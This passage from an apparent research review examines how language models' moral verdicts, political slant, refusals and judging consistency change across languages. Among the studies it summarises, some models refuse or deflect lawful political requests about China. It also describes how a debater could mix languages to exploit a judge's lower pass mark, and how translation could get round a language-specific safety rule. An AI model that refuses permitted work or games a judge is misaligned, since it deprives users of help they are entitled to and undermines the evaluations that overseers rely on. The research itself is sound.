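Farid and colleagues also examined the explanations that Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best overall average, gave for its verdicts. A second model rated how strongly ten ethical theories influenced each explanation. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being, was the strongest influence in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, was the strongest in Hindi, with 38%. An expert checked 40 of the ratings and found errors about twice as large in Hindi as in English.

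When Kumar and Jurgens asked the human annotators which principles their choices reflected, every group rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also emphasised people's rights, while Russian speakers leaned towards rules and Spanish speakers towards the good of the majority. Qwen's explanations match the Spanish speakers' leaning but not the Russian speakers', though the two sets of categories differ. Some of the uniformity in the explanations also comes from prompts that specified which theory to apply, as they did for several datasets. One Hindi prompt begins by describing the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics.

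A further analysis tested whether the models' choices were linked to the annotators' values, as measured by a questionnaire on moral foundations. The links were few and inconsistent. Concern for care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are not following community values, but the test could hardly have shown otherwise. Each annotator judged only seven dilemmas, and the models were given no information about the annotators. Even a model that matched Hindi speakers perfectly as a group could not have followed the values of the three people who labeled a particular dilemma.

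### Why other experiments point elsewhere

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found no general disadvantage for smaller languages. They translated 460 dilemmas from the Moral Machine into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, all now dated. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries made about 40 million choices about which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The groups differ in features such as age or number.

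They summarised each model's choices in each language as six shares: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then measured the distance from the human shares:

Misalignment = √( Σ (model share − human share)² )

The result is 0 for a perfect match and about 2.45 for the greatest possible mismatch. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human choices overall, it was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The model was closer to human preferences in Hindi than in English, the reverse of the average ranking in Farid and colleagues' data.

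The results conflict partly because the two teams scored answers differently. Farid and colleagues checked every verdict, so a model that guesses loses points. Jin and colleagues compared overall shares, which are about 50% on every feature for a model that guesses. If people chose 75 to 25 on each of the six features, guessing would produce a misalignment of 0.61, and only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6. Poor understanding of a language can push a model's choices towards 50–50, which may bring it closer to people on this measure.

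Jin and colleagues also began each answer for the model, so that it only had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save. This would have prevented many of the unreadable answers that may have lowered the Hindi scores. Their test for a disadvantage used a language's number of speakers, which is a poor guide to how much training text exists. Hindi, for example, has very many speakers but comparatively little text online.

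*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) takes a more favourable view of differences between languages. Aksoy gave four models, also old by now, a questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages. It has 36 statements about moral values, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. Scores varied by language; Mistral NeMo, for instance, averaged 3.97 on care in English, French, Spanish and Russian, but 3.13 in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Aksoy concludes that models adapt to "language-specific nuances" and do not impose English norms everywhere.

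The variation alone cannot support that conclusion, because mistakes would also make scores vary, and 100 repetitions make even small differences statistically significant. Aksoy's own comparison with human respondents is evidence against it, since the models' answers were closest to people's and most consistent with one another in English, and further from people's in Arabic and Japanese. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the differences are the opposite of what one would expect. Earlier comparisons had found that models resemble Westerners partly because the models give little weight to purity, yet in Aksoy's data purity scores were higher in the Western languages. Haslett and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that models perform worse in languages with less training data.

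### A test for adaptation

A change of verdict counts as adaptation only if it moves the model towards the judgements of the people concerned. For Hindi speakers, the gain from using their language is:

Gain = (agreement of the model's Hindi verdicts with Hindi speakers) − (agreement of its English verdicts with Hindi speakers)

A positive gain means that switching from English to Hindi brought the model's verdicts closer to Hindi speakers' answers. Random errors tend to make the gain negative. Suppose the English verdicts match Hindi speakers' answers on 70% of dilemmas, and switching to Hindi flips 20% of all verdicts at random. Most of those flips would hit verdicts that already matched, so the model would lose agreement on 14% of dilemmas and pick it up on 6%, for a gain of −8 points. The table shows how often the Hindi verdicts match Hindi speakers' answers, but not how often the English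 verdicts do. Farid and colleagues could calculate that from the answers they already have, because all six languages share the same dilemmas.

Haslett and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger and somewhat newer models than most of those above. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, two questionnaires in English and in Chinese, one on moral values and one on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries, using a measure of similarity that is 1 for an identical pattern of priorities and 0 for an unrelated one. The models adapted somewhat to the language, since using a group's own language raised similarity to that group by 0.017 on the first questionnaire and 0.042 on the second. But on the second questionnaire, the models were still closer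 to Americans than to Chinese people by 0.30, even when the researchers compared each group with the models' answers in that group's language. The Chinese models had nearly the same slant.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked whether models' moral verdicts in each language reflect the conditions in which its speakers live. Bribing an official for a permit, for example, may seem more excusable where permits are otherwise impossible to get. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated such acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. In a first preregistered experiment, which named the institutions openly, ratings differed across languages no more than they did for private matters such as deceiving a friend. A second experiment added vaguer versions of the scenarios, and ratings of these differed across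 languages more than ratings of private matters did. Powdthavee suggests that safety training produces a uniform response when a prompt openly mentions something like corruption.

That explanation remains tentative. The main planned comparison, between vague and open versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between languages matched differences in the quality of institutions only after Powdthavee excluded Chinese, an unplanned step. The differences were also small. On the vague scenarios, the standard deviation across languages was at most 0.34 points on the five-point scale. Powdthavee compared the models with indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Those indices do not measure what Bengali or Danish speakers think of a bribe, so even a clear match would leave the gain unmeasured.

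These larger models seem to vary less with language than Farid and colleagues' models did on average, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Among the open models, the larger versions of Qwen3.5 generally did better in Arabic and Hindi, but the largest Gemma 4 did worse in both than some smaller versions, so size alone does not explain the difference. All the commercial models in these experiments predate the current generation, which researchers would need to test separately.

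### Facts, safety rules and values

Whether a model should move towards the speakers' answers depends on the question. On a factual question, the right answer is the true one. If most speakers of a language believe a false rumour about a vaccine, a model that repeats it in that language has moved towards them and made an error. Some facts, such as the legal driving age, vary by country, but the correct answer for a given country is the same in any language.

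Safety rules should also hold across languages, for a different reason. A rule against helping someone build a bomb protects people outside the conversation, so the attitudes of those who share the user's language don't justify relaxing it. If the rule were looser in one language, anyone with a translation tool could use that language to get around it. The knowledge needed to apply the rules can legitimately vary. A model has to recognise a threat in Hindi slang that has no English equivalent, and it should give a suicidal user a helpline that works where the user lives.

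The test of adaptation fits value questions best, such as how much an adult child owes ageing parents or whether a host may set rules for guests. Reasonable people disagree about these, and a verdict that ignores what the people involved expect may be useless to them. People within a community also disagree, so a model that always gives the majority's answer can misrepresent the community. Jin and colleagues criticise GPT-4o mini for nearly always making the same choice where people were divided.

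Even on value questions, closer agreement is not always an improvement. The Moral Machine records how often people would save an executive over a homeless person, and a model could score better by copying that preference. Jin and colleagues say their data describe people's choices and do not prescribe what a system should do. Passing the test shows that a model has adapted to a community, but someone still has to decide whether that adaptation is desirable.

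### A language is not a culture

The test also requires knowing who the people concerned are, and the language of a prompt identifies them poorly. Spanish is spoken in Madrid and Mexico City, Arabic from Morocco to Iraq, and English in Texas, Lagos and Mumbai. Jin and colleagues had human choices by country and model choices by language, so they matched the two by weighting each language by how many people in a country speak it. They acknowledge that their translations did not distinguish British from American English or European from Mexican Spanish. Farid and colleagues say that they do not treat a language as a proxy for a culture, but a single set of "Arabic" labels still combines people from different societies.

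A model that disagrees with three Arabic-speaking annotators may agree with many other Arabic speakers, so a low score does not prove that it ignores Arab opinion. A model may also agree with all three and still be wrong about the user it is talking to. The problem is smaller for a language such as Danish, most of whose speakers live in one country.

Many people also use more than one language. A woman in Mumbai may ask about a quarrel with her brother in English at work and in Hindi at home, but her family's expectations are the same both times. If the verdict changes, at least one answer fits her situation worse. Her brother might put his side in the other language, and if each of them received a favourable verdict, the quarrel would be harder to settle. Information about the family and what its members expect of one another would be a better basis for adapting the verdict than the language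 either of them used.

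## Political and territorial questions asked in different languages

Public debates are mostly about political questions, such as who owns a disputed territory, whether a war was justified or how well a government rules. Governments have a stake in the answers and publish a lot of text to promote their own. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about territorial disputes, and found that language models of the time recalled different territorial claims in different languages. It left the question of where in the training data those claims originated to later work. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and found that the same model's moral assessments differed by language.

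### China's government, described in Chinese and in English

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, went further and looked for the cause. They asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both Chinese and English. They then translated each answer into the other language, so that readers could compare two answers in the same language without knowing which was the translation. Nine research assistants judged which answer reflected better on China, and they picked the one originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to guessing, so the model was not simply more complimentary in Chinese.

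When a language model rated the answers, the larger models of the time showed a stronger effect than the smaller ones. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same pattern.

These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. A model that reached the same conclusion in both languages but always worded it slightly more warmly in Chinese would score 100%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that answers are consistently more favourable in Chinese, but only weak evidence that switching languages reverses a model's conclusion.

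Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often models described its government favourably in its own language than in English. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It did not appear when models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it was specific to the country concerned.

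The published paper tested models that are now old, but the team has repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an online *Cross-National Audit*. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable in both languages, so comparing its answers between languages would reveal little of this slant.

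### From state media to a model's answer

The proposed explanation starts with governments, which add text to the web when they direct newspapers and remove it when they censor them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, gives an example. Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" effectively criminalise public disagreement with the state's position, so Russian web pages on the subject disproportionately express that position, whatever Russians think. The model's developers filter their Russian training data partly for this reason.

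The text then enters training sets, which companies build largely from copies of the web. State media is usually free to read, while many independent publishers charge for access or block the programs that collect pages. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents (1.64%) that shared long passages with state-coordinated media. They use this term for newspaper articles scripted by the government and news from an official app. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

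Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread by copying. This may be why a count by website gives a much lower figure. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that pages from state media outlets made up 0.2% of Chinese web text, compared with 7.8% of Belarusian and 17.8% of Uyghur. Removing those outlets from a Chinese training set would leave most of the copies in place.

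During training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. A question in Chinese consists of tokens that occurred mainly in Chinese text, so the answer depends more on what the model learned from that text. Companies do not publish their training data, but it appears to include state-coordinated media. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from such media, commercial models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly.

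This shows only that the texts could have an effect. To test whether they do, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training, on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary web pages. They then gave all the copies the same training in following English instructions.

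After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained on the full set of scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country", while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

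The scripted articles also influenced answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. This experiment is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and the answers changed most in the language of that text.

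The experiment does not measure how much of the difference in commercial models has this cause. The documents were added at the end of training, when text has an outsized influence, whereas a commercial developer mixes such documents with trillions of other words. Ordinary web pages also had an effect, which suggests that some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. That text could reflect popular patriotism as well as propaganda and censorship.

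State media can also reach a model through a web search, without further training. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media before asking them BorderLines questions, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Debaters who search for evidence would find the same material, even if they debated in English.

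### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, measured the size of such differences on more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages. The statements came in opposing pairs. One, for example, bases a legitimate Russian claim to Crimea on historical ties, and its partner bases a Ukrainian claim on internationally recognised borders. The measure is:

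Balance = (average agreement with pro-Russian statements) − (average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements)

The balance runs from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian). If a language makes models more inclined to agree with everything, both averages rise equally and the balance stays the same.

The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. It was negative in all 112 languages, so a judge asked only which side had the better case would, on average, favour Ukraine in every one. The 25.5-point difference between Ukrainian and Russian would matter more if the judge had to decide whether a claim met a demanding standard of proof. An average over ten topics can also hide a reversal on one of them.

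Chupilkin averaged the scores of each country's official languages to compare the balances with political attitudes. Countries with more pro-Russian scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 countries). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but did not trace any of it to that data.

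A simpler explanation for small languages is that the models understand them poorly, which can pull answers towards the middle, as with the Moral Machine dilemmas. Here, a balance closer to zero looks like a move towards Russia. The least pro-Ukrainian balance, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. That country also had the least pro-Ukrainian score of any country, −38.3. If this score is a simple average of its official languages, Sango and French, the French balance is about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country's −47.9. The country is therefore at the end of the ranking because of Sango, perhaps because the models understand it badly. Poor understanding is a much less likely explanation for Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

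### Answer format, wording and translation

Chupilkin's models had to give a rating even where they might otherwise have set out both sides, and critics of political tests for language models argue that such forced choices exaggerate opinions. A test's format can change the opinion a model appears to hold. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire and then had eight of them vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire the models tended to agree most with left-wing parties, but on the referenda five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Waight and colleagues let their models answer freely, although their raters still had to pick the more favourable of two answers even when the two hardly differed.

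Another objection is that rewording a question within one language can also change the answer. Barmettler cites Röttger and colleagues (2024), who compared models' scores on a popular political test to a spinning arrow. Barmettler also cites a later audit in which phrasing accounted for under 2% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for over 90%. The audit supports comparisons between models, but a small effect of phrasing could still be as large as an effect of language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by taking the majority answer across three paraphrases of each prompt, though its prompts name the parties to a dispute in a fixed order. Chupilkin's ten repetitions control for run-to-run variation but not for wording. Dropping any one pair of statements barely changed the ranking of countries, so no single oddly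 worded topic produced the pattern.

Translation is harder to control, because political terms often have no neutral equivalent. Russian has two prepositions for "in Ukraine", and a writer's choice between them can signal a view of Ukraine's independence. Chupilkin relied on automated translations and checks. Waight and colleagues hid the language of the answers from the raters, but this could not ensure that the Chinese and English questions meant the same thing. Their questions about other countries make a general translation problem unlikely, but particular Chinese political terms could still be a problem. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes a bias about Taiwan that depends on which script the Chinese is written in, and changing the script requires much less translation than changing the language.

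Barmettler's referenda offer the best control for translation, because the Swiss government publishes its own explanations of each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The models read a short official summary and voted yes or no. The share of referenda on which a model gave the same answer in every language, leaving out refusals, was:

| Model | Same vote in every language |
|---|---|
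| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% |

Mistral supported 17% of the proposals in German and 82% of those it answered in Romansh. Its verdicts on concrete political decisions flipped with the language, and mistranslation is an unlikely cause because the wording was official. But each model voted only once per language, at temperature 0, so some flips may be noise.

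A model may also vote consistently across languages because it memorized the results or because it votes no on most proposals. GPT-5.4's German votes matched the real result in 97.9% of the referenda. If it was partly recalling the results from its training data, it would give the same answer in any language. Grok voted no on at least 83% of proposals in each language. Random votes at those rates would agree across all four languages about 61% of the time, so Grok's 83.3% consistency is less impressive than it seems.

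The differences between the models' French and German answers did not follow the differences between French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters. With only 48 referenda, the test could have missed a modest relationship, but it provides no evidence that the models adapted to each group's views.

### Questions that models decline in one language and answer in another

A model that declines a political question in one language would leave its side of a debate undefended there. Barmettler cites work by Urman and Makhortykh (2025) on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. The Swiss experiment also produced large differences:

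| Questions and model | Higher refusal rate | Lower refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Putin, Bard** | Russian: 90% | English: 19% |
| **Swiss referenda, Gemini 3.1 Pro** | German: 98% | Romansh: 54% |
| **Swiss referenda, Mistral Large** | Romansh: 42% | German: 0% |

The Swiss refusal figures probably include some answers that were not refusals, because Barmettler also counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs. A model that discussed the proposal without voting would be counted as refusing. Gemini's refusal rate in German dropped to 13% when it received the full booklet with arguments from both sides, so a debate that supplied such material might avoid many of these refusals.

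For questions about China, the developer's country can matter more than the language. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the models from Chinese companies declined 10% to 60% of the questions, while the others declined at most 2.8%. Refusals were generally more common in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. Training text alone would not produce that pattern. Pan and Xu point to Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict political content, although their comparison cannot prove that the regulations are the cause.

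Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful political activity, changing only the cities and the name of the government in each request. Kimi K2.6, for instance, planned a petition for a Canadian city but declined to plan one for Chinese cities. In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of the same requests about a foreign democracy, a gap of 62 points. In Chinese, the gap was about 42 points smaller.

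The models refused outright less often in Chinese than in English, but they deflected more often, by recommending official channels or heavily qualifying their help. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals reduced the difference in refusal rates but did not remove it. In a debate, a judge might mistake a deflection for a weak argument and mark that side down.

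Refusals also affect measurements of slant. The *Cross-National Audit* leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions missing from DeepSeek's result may well include the most sensitive ones.

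## The same answer put before an AI judge in different languages

The political experiments asked models for their own opinions. A judge rules on what another person or model has written, so its verdict should depend on the text's content, not its language. Three experiments between May 2025 and November 2026 tested judges on material with the same meaning in every language. In the first, the judges were inconsistent. In the second, the best judge gave almost the same verdicts in 23 languages, but differences in method exaggerate the contrast between the two results. The third kept the text fixed and translated the rule that the judge applied.

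### Correct answers in 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges, all now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse). The models judged answers to questions about a passage, answers to maths problems, translations, summaries and replies in a dialogue, across 25 languages in total. They judged each item in one language at a time and marked it correct or incorrect or, in a second version of the test, graded it from 1 to 5.

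Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. The individual results in their paper average somewhat less, 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be highest for European languages and was lowest for low-resource ones. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu matched its English verdicts no better than chance (a kappa of 0.002).

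Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but asking judges for an explanation helped. It raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on grading answers about a passage. Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote of three open models. On yes-or-no verdicts, the vote usually had a higher kappa than the worst of the three, but it beat the best on only two of the five kinds of material. A vote therefore reduces the risk of unknowingly relying on the weakest judge, but a user who knows which judge is best could often do better with that judge alone.

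All the answers in this experiment were correct, because wrong answers that match exactly across languages are hard to obtain, so a judge that accepted everything would have had perfect accuracy. The lack of wrong answers also distorts kappa.

### How lopsided answers lower kappa

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers about a passage, and its kappa across languages was 0.14. That sounds barely better than chance, but two judges who each say "correct" 97.67% of the time will agree very often by chance alone:

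C = 0.9767² + 0.0233² ≈ 0.9545

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that GPT-3.5 actually achieved:

A = C + κ × (1 − C) ≈ 0.9545 + 0.14 × 0.0455 ≈ 0.961

The judge's verdicts in any two languages matched on about 96% of answers. Chance alone would produce over 95% agreement, so even a judge that rarely changes its verdict between languages can get a low kappa.

Now suppose a judge has the same 96.1% agreement on a set of answers, half of them right and half wrong, and accepts half of the set. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.961 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.92, even though the judge's verdicts flip as often as before.

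The same calculation for some of Fu and Liu's other results shows how poorly kappa tracks the number of flips:

| Judge and material | Answers accepted | Kappa | Verdicts that differ between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, passage questions** | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
| **GPT-4o, passage questions** | 92.0% | 0.37 | 9% |
| **GPT-4o, maths** | 85.0% | 0.24 | 20% |
| **GPT-4o, summaries** | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |
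| **Llama 3.3, translations** | 53.6% | 0.15 | 42% |

GPT-4o has a higher kappa than GPT-3.5 on the passage questions, although its verdicts differed between languages more than twice as often. GPT-4o's kappa is more than twice as high for summaries as for maths, even though its verdicts differed at nearly the same rate on both.

Lopsided answers do not fully explain the result. Averaged over all five judges and all five kinds of material, about 22% of yes-or-no verdicts differed between two languages, so the judges were inconsistent. The choice of measure also affects which judge looks most consistent. Fu and Liu rate GPT-4o as the most consistent and see no clear benefit from Aya Expanse's specialised multilingual training. By raw agreement, Aya Expanse was more consistent than GPT-4o on everything except maths. Raw agreement, though, favours a judge that accepts nearly everything, so separating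 consistency from leniency requires a test that includes wrong answers.

### Right and wrong answers in 23 languages

Liu and colleagues, including Fu, ran such a test with 311 multiple-choice questions. Half of the answers the judges checked were wrong. The team compared GPT-6.1 with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, and with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of text. On this test, Jev cost about 3% as much as GPT-6.1.

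| | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict as in English** | 97.8% | 93.4% | 85.7% |
| **Kappa across 23 languages** | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| **Accuracy in English** | 97.3% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| **Accuracy in Yoruba** | 93.1% | 74.9% | 68.8% |

Raw agreement between languages differs less across the two experiments than their kappas of 0.3 and 0.95 suggest. Chance agreement is close to 0.5 in the newer test, so its kappas correspond to about 97.5%, 90.5% and 81.5% agreement between any two languages, compared with an average of 78% in the first experiment. GPT-6.1 is well above that average, but Qwen3.8-27B is only slightly above it, although its kappa is more than double the older average. The experiments used different tasks, so even the raw percentages can't show how much judges improved in the 18 months between them.

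The multiple-choice test also suits a knowledgeable judge. GPT-6.1 saw all four options and could usually have answered the question itself. When it could, it only had to compare the proposed option with its own answer.

When Jev's verdict differed from its English one, the new verdict was usually wrong. In the seven low-resource languages, 10.5% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. Its most common error was to accept a wrong answer it had rejected in English. Jev did this with about one in six wrong answers, compared with about one in 50 for GPT-6.1. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting right answers it had accepted in English. On one question, all three judges were right in English, but in Welsh Jev accepted the wrong answer and Qwen rejected the right one.

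A language being low-resource is only a rough sign that Jev's verdicts will be unreliable. Albanian and Yoruba are both low-resource, but Jev gave the same verdict as in English on 96.8% of answers in Albanian and 77.5% in Yoruba. Jev's own probabilities are a more direct sign. Verdicts it gave a probability of at least 95% were right 99.2% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. When Liu and colleagues passed roughly the least confident tenth of Jev's verdicts to GPT-6.1, overall accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%.

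### Generous scores and fixed pass marks

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that many judges give higher scores to answers in languages with less training text. They gave eight older judges professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Four were general models that scored answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which output numerical scores that developers can use to train other models. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to receive the highest scores, and those in English and Western European languages the lowest. On the five-point scale, the gap for identical content was about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

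A judge that adds the same amount to every Hindi score will still prefer the better of two Hindi answers, but the extra points can lift a weak answer over a fixed pass mark. On a set of safety questions, one reward model ranked the better answer first in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. With a single pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In the debate about the Korean bridge, inflated scores would matter little if the judge had to decide which side argued better, but they could matter a lot if it had to decide whether the side for closure had met a required standard of proof.

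Zhou and colleagues investigated whether the judges' uncertainty causes the generosity. The judges did tend to score text higher when they found it less predictable, but language still affected the scores after the researchers accounted for this.

Setting a separate pass mark for each language makes a judge easier to manipulate. Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi content, and language-detection software labelled 44% of these mixtures as English. The judge then applied the lower English pass mark to them, and its acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. A debater trained to win could learn to mix languages to get the lower pass mark.

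Language still has some effect when a judge compares two answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), 10.7% to 14.4% of preferences changed when the material was in Chinese or switched between languages. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87.8% in English to 83.7% in Chinese. In *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 22 models compared image descriptions and answers about charts in 25 languages. Accuracy varied substantially with the language, though much less for some judges than for others. On one test, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ranged from 35.8% to 42.8%. These figures are averages, so changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right could cancel out.

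The risk is greater when the two sides use different languages. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), when one answer was in English and the other in the language of the question, some judges almost always chose the English answer and others almost always chose the other. If each debater spoke a different language, such a judge could favour one of them regardless of what either argued.

### The same rule in Korean and English

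Han and Kim tested the language of the rubric. They had Claude draft 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave in an emotional-support conversation, each in four forms. Two, a plain requirement and a negated sentence, had the same meaning. The other two, one adding a condition to the requirement and the other an exception, also had the same meaning as each other. Six inexpensive models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether a conversation met the criterion, violated it or fell outside it.

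AI judges from different companies agreed with one another more when the rubric was in English (average kappa 0.745) than when it was in Korean (0.687), even though the conversations were in Korean. The gap is modest but unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.072). Han and Kim had no human verdicts, so they could not test whether the English rubric also made the judges more accurate.

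Each judge also changed some of its own verdicts with the language of the rubric. The kappa for Han and Kim's repeated runs puts a limit on how many of these flips were random. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least one third, so two identical runs can differ in at most (1 − κ) × ⅔ of cases. This gives the last column:

| Judge | Verdicts that flip with the rubric's language | Verdicts that differ between identical runs |
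|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 7.9% | at most 1.9% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 12.7% | at most 9.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 13.3% | at most 3.3% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 15.2% | at most 6.9% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 15.4% | at most 4.2% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 20.9% | at most 17.5% |

Most of the flips by Claude Sonnet and the two Gemini models must come from the change of language, but most of those by GPT-5.4 nano could be random. The comparison is approximate because the repeated requests covered only 36 of the short conversations Claude wrote for the test.

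Unlike the work on moral dilemmas, this experiment also tested a change of wording within one language. Switching a requirement between its plain and negated forms flipped 12.1% of verdicts with the English rubric and 14.1% with the Korean one. Translating a plain requirement flipped 10.8%. Translating a requirement therefore changed about as many verdicts as rewording it as a negative sentence in the same language.

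Negated rules in Korean caused the most trouble. One plain requirement was that the counsellor should summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated form said that the counsellor "does not finish the counselor's final turn without summarizing what was discussed". Given a conversation that ended with a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly found that the counsellor had met the plain requirement in both languages and the negated one in English. With the negated Korean rule, it correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but it reversed the rule and gave the summary as its reason for returning "violated".

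On that criterion, Han and Kim found 25 cases in which a judge's verdicts on the plain and negated forms contradicted each other in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the verdict on the negated Korean rule was the opposite of the other three. A person who checked only whether the judge had described the conversation accurately would miss the error.

On the short constructed conversations, the average kappa between companies for plain requirements was 0.83 in Korean and 0.89 in English. For negated requirements, it was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. Most of this larger gap came from five of the 12 criteria, each with only 12 conversations. On the other seven, the differences were small and kappa was sometimes higher in Korean. No person had reviewed the rules beforehand, so the cause may be a few awkward Korean sentences rather than Korean negation in general.

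Asking the judges to write a reason before the verdict raised agreement in both languages, but a gap remained. Adding examples to the rules did not narrow it either. Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, did better. It gave contradictory verdicts on the plain and negated forms in 3.5% of the constructed cases in Korean and in none in English, although some of its answers were missing. Han and Kim recommend stating Korean rules affirmatively where possible and checking negated or conditional ones with several judges before use.

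### English instructions as a remedy

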